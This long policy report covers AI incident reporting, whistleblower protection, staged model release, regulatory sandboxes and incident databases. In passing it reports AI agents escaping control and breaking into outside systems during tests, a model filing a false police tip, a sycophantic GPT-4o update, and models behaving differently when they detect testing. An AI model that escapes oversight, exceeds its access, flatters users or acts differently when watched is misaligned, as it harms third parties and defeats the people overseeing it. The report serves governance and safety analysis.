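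EU protection still depends on a violation of the law, so the dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal testing also affects whistleblowers. The directive does, however, protect a worker who reasonably but wrongly believed that the law applied. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law.

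Whistleblowers can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a manager's decision to ignore an alert. Evidence like that would help a court decide whether OpenAI followed its own policies.

### Researchers outside the companies

Some of the 2026 escapes became public only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters. Outsiders usually can't see a developer's internal tests, but an agent that escapes may leave traces on other people's computers.

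Researchers who test AI models for harmful behaviour take legal risks. The main US law against hacking prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and many AI companies' terms of service forbid people from provoking harmful behaviour in their models. A company can also close a researcher's account, which ends the research without a lawsuit.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for dangerous advice instead of security flaws. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies could make this promise without legislation, but they could also withdraw it or interpret "good faith" narrowly.

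The December memo could help researchers as well as companies. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reports that the memo asks agencies to consider limiting the liability of individuals who find a weakness and report it to the government so that someone can fix it. Agencies would still have to decide whether a dangerous behaviour in an AI model counts as a weakness.

Independent reporting also covers systems that no large developer monitors. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. The worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next, used freely available AI models running on local computers and could change its strategy as it spread.

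According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. If one of these fails on a small company's computer, the original developer may never find out. A safe harbour for frontier developers would not help uncover that failure, so users and independent researchers need somewhere to report it.

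### A shared exchange without a NASA

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), where organisations could share AI security incidents. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal. The exchange is meant to let AI developers and users share failures without every report leading to an enforcement action, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

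Writing in CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, supports the idea of SAFE but criticises its design. He once reported his own accidental entry into restricted airspace to NASA's reporting system, and he argues that SAFE lacks a neutral public body like NASA to receive reports. The participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments and standards bodies would only be "non-controlling observers".

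The people who run such a system decide what counts as an incident and which lessons to publish. Accascina wants public-interest bodies to take part in those decisions from the start. He cites the management of internet addresses, where the US government's 1998 plan led to private coordination under a body called ICANN. That arrangement didn't gain broad international legitimacy until 2016. SAFE could avoid a similar delay by admitting the OECD or UN bodies before its pilot settles the categories and procedures.

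Accascina also wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and warn of specific risks, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. If the lessons stayed private, developers outside the exchange would keep making mistakes that its members already understood.

Confidentiality may be harder to maintain than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of a failure may identify the company. A private exchange also can't waive a government penalty, and its members' agreement to keep reports secret would not by itself block a subpoena like Bonta's. To offer developers anything like the pilots' bargain, SAFE would need a regulator or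 legislature to protect the reports it receives.

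## Staged release and regulatory sandboxes for AI

Staged release is meant to make failures happen while few people are exposed to them, whereas a safe harbour encourages companies to report failures that have already happened. AI companies already release many of their models in stages, but they mostly decide for themselves what the stages are and when to move to the next one. Governments have put more effort into regulatory sandboxes, which mainly serve smaller companies whose products would otherwise conflict with existing rules.

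### From GPT-2 to restricted access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing English. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how believable the text was and how well software could detect it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

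This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because the model may never have been very dangerous. The delay also became much less effective in August, when two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model.

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release because it published the model's weights for anyone to download. Most leading developers now keep their best models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet, so the developers can withdraw or replace a model after releasing it.

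| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's staff and its AI agents | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Yes, but not any harm already done outside the company |
| Outside testers | Hired experts and government institutes | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Yes |
| Restricted access | Vetted customers | How well the model does specialist work | Yes, unless someone copies the weights |
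| General release | Anyone with an account | Rare failures, misuse and effects on ordinary users | Mostly, though customers may depend on the model by then |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Faults that outsiders find by studying or altering it | No |

Developers often skip stages or run several at once.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

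According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had already been through automated tests, conversations with expert testers, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. The automated tests looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

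A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks pushed the model towards agreeing with people. It then used similar ratings to judge the result. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in a test like this.

OpenAI gave the update to everyone within two days, but took until the third day to conclude that something was wrong. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the update, although it might also have produced fewer complaints. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick partial fix. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

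OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the ratings were good. That promise is probably the most useful change, because the company had overruled the experts who noticed a problem. Volunteers may be less helpful if they are mostly enthusiasts.

### A restricted release for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or protect important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before criminals obtained a comparable model.

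Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic had also learned that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. A restricted stage like this should therefore last long enough for people to repair the flaws, which could take much longer than finding them.

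The company also concluded that it needed better safeguards before releasing such a model widely, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. This is a sensible use of staged release because a safeguard failure does less damage when the model is weaker.

Vetting users did not fully control access. That same month, Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's systems.

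*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic was still holding back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches, so this stage involved a real decision. Outsiders could judge that decision better if they knew what error rate the classifiers had to reach.

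### Why staging is harder for AI

Open weights are the clearest limit on staged release. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't repair the copies or see how anyone uses them, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Restricted weights can also become open without the developer intending it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

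A developer can reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers for some months before publishing the weights. Many failures would then appear while the developer could still withdraw the model. It should also test a version without safeguards, because some users will remove them. OpenAI ran a similar test before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training a copy to be more dangerous in biology and hacking.

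Small stages also often miss rare misuse. If one user in a million wants help with a serious attack, a release to 10,000 people will probably include none of them, while a service with 500 million users would have about 500. Vetting users makes this misuse even less likely to appear, because it is designed to keep these people out. Restricted access can show what a model can do, but the developer has to rely on testers who imitate attackers to learn how others might misuse it.

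Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as several have in safety research. Real users can provide better evidence because their requests are not artificial, but failures can then cause real harm. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of ordinary use.

Finally, a staging rule that began at public release would miss harm that can now happen earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. It would also miss internal use, which has itself become a large deployment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

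### The EU's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up or join at least one AI regulatory sandbox. Companies enter voluntarily and agree on a plan with a national authority, which can allow trials in real-world conditions.

EU lawmakers have postponed the deadline for the sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox (The Regulatory Review, *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, 2026). That sandbox, in Spain, opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) gives the same count but dates it to August 2025, so the number may have risen since.

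The count also depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) describes Denmark's sandbox as operational too. The scheme began largely as advice on data protection law, which may explain why other sources leave it out.

Companies in an EU sandbox still have to obey the AI Act, but they won't be fined for breaking it if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They must still compensate anyone they injure. The authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. It also writes an exit report on the results, which is published only if both it and the company agree. National authorities must also report each year on their sandboxes, including any incidents and lessons.

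Spain's authority used its first trials to write guidelines, which it published in December 2025. They help other companies comply with the Act, but they do not record how often the 12 systems failed or whether anyone was harmed.

The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. These rules are closer to a staged trial:

- An authority must approve the plan, although silence for 30 days usually counts as approval.
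- Participants must normally give informed consent.
- The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- It must report serious incidents and either fix the problem or suspend the test.

The 2026 amendments extend real-world testing to AI in more products, including some kinds of vehicle and aircraft. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, expects the wider testing rules and a new EU-level sandbox to remove much of the practical risk for companies in health, finance and education (*What European startups and SMEs should know*, 2026). The EU's AI Office may run that sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. When the amendments were still a proposal, the law firm CMS expected the sandbox to start in 2028.

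These sandboxes do little to stage the release of frontier models. Companies join a sandbox because it relaxes a rule that stands in their way, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a sandbox to release a general-purpose model. The sandboxes may still reveal failures in products built on those models, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants.

### Britain, Utah, Texas and Congress

The UK government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in October 2025. It would suspend or change selected rules for supervised trials in fields such as health care and transport. The proposal rules out relaxing some protections, including those for safety, consumers and workers. Britain already has a narrower scheme for medical AI, the AI Airlock, which advises companies but does not exempt them from the rules. Its pilot produced public reports on how to test and monitor medical AI products.

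The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | What it can relax | What companies must report | What the public or legislators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Fines, if the company follows guidance | Test results, for the exit report | Annual reports, and exit reports by agreement |
| UK AI Growth Lab (2025 proposal) | Selected rules during a trial | Terms not settled in the proposal | Not settled in the proposal |
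| Utah's AI learning laboratory | Penalties and rules named in an agreement, for up to two years | Consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorised data use, immediately | Annual findings for legislators |
| Texas sandbox | Selected state rules, for up to three years | Performance, risks and user feedback, every three months | An annual report to the legislature |
| SANDBOX Act (2025 bill in Congress) | Selected federal rules, for up to ten years | Harmful incidents, within 72 hours | An annual report to Congress |

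Utah has the most developed US scheme. Its AI office studied mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law regulating them. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions without that review.

This is a real stage with a defined size, but it can't detect rare mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. That is enough evidence to continue the trial carefully, but not enough to stop checking the AI's work. The number and type of errors those doctors find would be a more useful safety result than the number of companies in the scheme.

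The Texas sandbox opened under a state AI law that took effect in January 2026. The attorney general can't penalise a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived, but the law's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage suicide, still apply. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) lists Delaware as another state that has approved a sandbox.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal rule, and the agency responsible for that rule would have 90 days to object. Each waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals. Applicants would have to explain how the benefits outweigh the risks to health, safety and consumers. A separate bill would create similar programmes at the federal financial regulators.

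None of these schemes appears to have published a comparison of harm inside and outside its sandbox. Supporters more often cite investment. The Future of Life Institute notes that firms that completed tests in Britain's financial sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Cornelli and colleagues found a rise of only 15%. The first figure is probably so much higher because the regulator chose promising firms.

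### Proposals to make stages compulsory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposal from a leading developer in June 2026, when he asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is developing so quickly.

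Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a new law:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
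- An agency could hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggests an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have used models for years to write routine code and filter data.

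The power to stop a model before release may matter more than the wait. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the government could block a training run as well as a launch, a power he compares to a licence to train. Someone outside the company could then intervene before the first public stage.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh adds that staff may still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training for its next models by at least six weeks, to better protect their weights and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted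 the delay.

A wait is useful only if someone studies the model during it. Anthropic took between ten weeks and seven months to find the false police tip and its models' break-ins in January and April. At that speed, it would have found none of them during a 14-day wait, and during a 90-day wait it would have found the tip but perhaps neither break-in. Better monitoring should shorten these delays and probably matters more than the exact length of the wait.

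The waiting period alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. It restricts research that makes future models more capable, whereas OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Amodei's requirements for risk assessment and outside evaluators are more relevant to that failure.

Others would rely more on agreement among the companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that it includes no waiting period or government enforcement role. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six companies have also signed a White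 House accord on safety practices, but its commitments are voluntary.

### Objections to staging and sandboxes

Delaying a model's release withholds its benefits, even if the model is dangerous. Anthropic's restricted release helped about 50 organisations find flaws, but a small hospital or software project outside the programme had to wait for someone else to help it. Delaying a model that could speed up medical research would also withhold that help from researchers. The proposed waiting period would withhold less than a ban on release, because it restricts only one use of the model. Customers could still benefit from the model's other uses, provided it passed the other checks.

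A company that waits may also fall behind rivals that don't. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of a company's lead. A US law would solve that problem among US companies but would not bind Chinese developers. If the US is six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their pace, two 90-day waits could erase that lead. This is the worst case, because US researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

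The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the plan is far too modest. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly 12 to 18 months. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

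The disagreement depends on what people would do with the extra time. An extra year is valuable if researchers can use it to find and fix dangerous faults, but much less valuable if the faults appear only in models too powerful to control.

Critics also worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Amodei's later plan partly answers this objection, because a government agency would make the decisions and the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period would also tend to set back the leader more than the companies behind it. Testing and licensing are a bigger concern, since an established company can more easily afford the staff to handle them.

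Whoever defines "significantly greater capabilities" would have a lot of power too. A developer could avoid the wait by making several small improvements, each just below the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in an OpenAI proposal, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure the risks. Most of the institutions needed to assess models don't exist yet.

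Regulatory sandboxes face the opposite complaint, that they are disguised deregulation. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, which allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements (The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026)). Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) had approvingly described the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least strict national sandbox, which would push authorities to compete for them.

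Relaxing a rule can be a fair way to find out whether it is necessary, but only if there is a record of what went wrong without it. A company with a bad result has a strong incentive to keep its exit report private, and an authority that wants its sandbox to look successful may agree. Governments could prevent this by making publication of failures a condition of entry, with names removed where necessary, and by ending a waiver automatically if the company doesn't supply the results.

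## AI incident databases and surveys: what the counts can show

Several organisations collect AI failures in public, searchable databases. They can include failures that developers neither chose nor were required to report to a regulator. But the databases depend mostly on news coverage, so their totals are a poor measure of how often AI fails.

### Four public collections

| | How an event gets in | Who classifies it | Near misses |
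|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | The public or editors submit published reports | Human editors | Included |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | Software scans the news | Language models | Recorded separately, as "hazards" |
| AIAAIC Repository | The public or editors submit published reports | Human editors | Included if the event could have caused harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Comes from AIID | A language model | Same as AIID |

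AIID's definition of an incident covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). One entry is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the monitor almost automatically. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models check about 1,000 AI-related events a day, discard the irrelevant ones, and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Another model merges likely duplicates. The OECD puts the number of events left each day at about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

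AIM is the largest of these collections. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts about 2,700 incidents and hazards in AIM for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The other collections are much smaller. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 entries from AIID and 1,478 from AIAAIC, so each had at least that many. The MIT tracker adds no events of its own.

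### Why the totals mislead

A failure that never reaches the news will usually be missing from these databases. Claude's January break-in could not have entered any of them until Anthropic announced it in September. One article can also cover many failures. The public learned from a single lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but an editor can't write 80 useful entries without details of each case.

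Definitions affect the totals too. The World Internet Conference's figures combine incidents with hazards, so a rise in warnings about possible harm could be mistaken for a rise in actual harm.

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and some of their children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues explain that this could count as one incident or as one for each family, and that its start and end are unclear. Similarly, Claude's 20 visa applications could count as one failure or 20.

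AIID's editors have proposed recording repeats of the same failure as "variants" of the original entry, so a count of entries could miss them. AIM can count one event several times because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a failure that leads to an investigation and a trial could produce several records.

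### How reports can double while AI gets safer

None of these databases records how much people use AI, so they can't give a failure rate. Suppose a database receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

| | Year 1 | Year 2: more use | Year 2: better reporting | Year 2: worse AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
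| Failures per million uses | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total failures | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share reported | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If use of an AI quadruples and each use becomes half as likely to fail, the total number of failures still doubles. Someone deciding whether to use the AI needs the failure rate, while a government planning help for victims needs the total, but the number of reports alone doesn't show either.

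Records in the OECD's AIM rose by about 70% from 2024 to 2025. The World Internet Conference warns that this doesn't mean incidents rose by the same amount, because news coverage and collection methods can also affect the total. The OECD switched AIM from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024, and later began reclassifying earlier records to make them consistent.

### What companies do after a failure

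Incident databases can help researchers study how people respond to failures. Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. A language model extracted the responses each article described, such as an apology, a lawsuit or a product withdrawal, and then gave each entry up to five of 32 labels.

The model found responses in 6,902 articles, and the analysis covers 6,893 of them. Investigations were the most common response, appearing in 30% to 43% of these articles, depending on the database. Denial or avoidance appeared in 3% to 4%, which is probably too low because a company's silence rarely makes the news. Journalists are also more likely to cover lawsuits and fines than a company quietly retraining its model.

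To check the labels, two people independently labelled 300 entries, and they chose exactly the same set for only 27%. Popchanovska and colleagues also used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both people chose by the number that either chose. If one person chose "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chose "investigation" and "denial", the index would be 1/3. Across all 300 entries, it was 0.66. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

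The language model agreed with each person slightly more than the people agreed with each other. The people and the model had only the names of the labels, without definitions, so the test shows that they interpreted the names similarly but doesn't show that they applied the definitions correctly.

Some labels were clearly wrong. In one entry, ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man murdered two of his sons. The labelling model marked this as a case in which someone had restricted an AI system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product.

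The study can't show which responses work, because a company's promise to fix a problem can receive the same label as an actual repair, and the articles often don't cover what happened afterward. The databases are more useful for showing that a type of failure recurs. For example, they include court cases from New York, Utah and California in which lawyers submitted legal citations that AI had invented.

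### Failures that people notice before software does

Companies' internal records can include failures that never reach the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

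Part of the difference may be that the AI services were newer. Nearly half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services.

A monitor can easily detect that a service has stopped responding, but it may miss a fluent answer that is wrong. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported these invalid answers. An AI company that relied only on automatic alerts would miss failures that its customers could see.

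Most of Microsoft's incidents were not the kind that AI safety laws are meant to catch. Among the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail, about half involved poor performance, 36% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output. The 38.3% figure also covers only incidents that people or monitors detected, so it can't show how many failures both missed.

The number of incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4's release in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the popularity of GPT models. Without usage figures, readers can't tell whether the failure rate rose or fell.

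### Reporting arrangements in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference also compared how well 24 countries were prepared to manage risks from advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards.

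A country counted as having incident reporting only if it had an official channel, a legal duty to report, and published records since 2024 of authorities receiving or handling specific AI incidents. A confidential scheme that published no such records would not count, even if it worked well. The researchers also counted an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it in their sources.

The comparison therefore shows roughly which countries have visible reporting systems, but it doesn't measure whether those systems prevent harm. The 24 countries were not a random sample, and France, Germany and Italy all received credit for the same EU laws.

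### What people say and what they do

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that AI companies might adopt. One was reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers. On average, about 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and those who worked at AI companies agreed more than the others did.

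The survey is weak evidence of what companies will do. The experts said what companies should do in general, without having to decide whether to report an embarrassing failure of their own. The survey was also small, and people who care about AI safety may have been more likely to answer it.

In 2026, companies acted less consistently than this support suggests. For example, OpenAI argued for outside scrutiny, but California accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

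Willingness to report can also be a poor guide to the number of reports. At one of the US railway pilot sites, workers became less willing to report but still filed far more reports per worker than at any other site. A better survey would describe specific failures and ask AI staff whether they would report each one. Researchers would then compare the answers with the company's records of similar cases.

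### Data that would make the counts useful

**Exposure figures** would make it possible to calculate failure rates. Developers could tell a regulator how many tasks their agents perform each month, broken down by type of work and level of access. Without this breakdown, a developer could lower its apparent failure rate by adding millions of trivial tasks. Most public accounts of AI failures lack a denominator, but Anthropic's search of its past security tests had one, and California's mileage rule provides one for self-driving cars.

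**Common fields** would make reports from different countries easier to combine. OECD's *AI Incidents* argues that reporting should be consistent worldwide so that governments and companies can learn from failures elsewhere. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which cover what happened, who was harmed and how, where the AI was used, and details of the data, the model and its task. Sidhu and colleagues describe the framework as a proposed global benchmark, and countries can adapt it to their own laws.

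The disagreements between the two people who labelled the 300 entries suggest that a shared form would also need clear definitions and worked examples to help people fill it in the same way. A common reference number for each incident would help researchers find duplicates. Cybersecurity already has such a system, called CVE, for publicly known software flaws.

Matching records could also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a regulator has reports of 100 incidents, a public database lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The regulator then has reports of a quarter of the database's incidents. If it also has reports of a quarter of all incidents, there were about 400 in total. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Famous failures will probably appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

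Knowing the root causes of incidents would show which failures need the same repair. One classification that the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses separates known causes from possible ones, but by 2024 its users had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. News articles seldom contain enough technical detail to establish a cause, so the database's editors would need information from developers or official investigators.

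**Follow-up on fixes** would show whether a repair worked. At Microsoft, code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing the code. They often restored the service with a faster measure, such as returning to an earlier version. A database should therefore record when the developer fixed the underlying cause, how it tested the repair, and whether the failure happened again. An entry on Waymo's freeway incidents that closed with the recall would have left out the failures in November.
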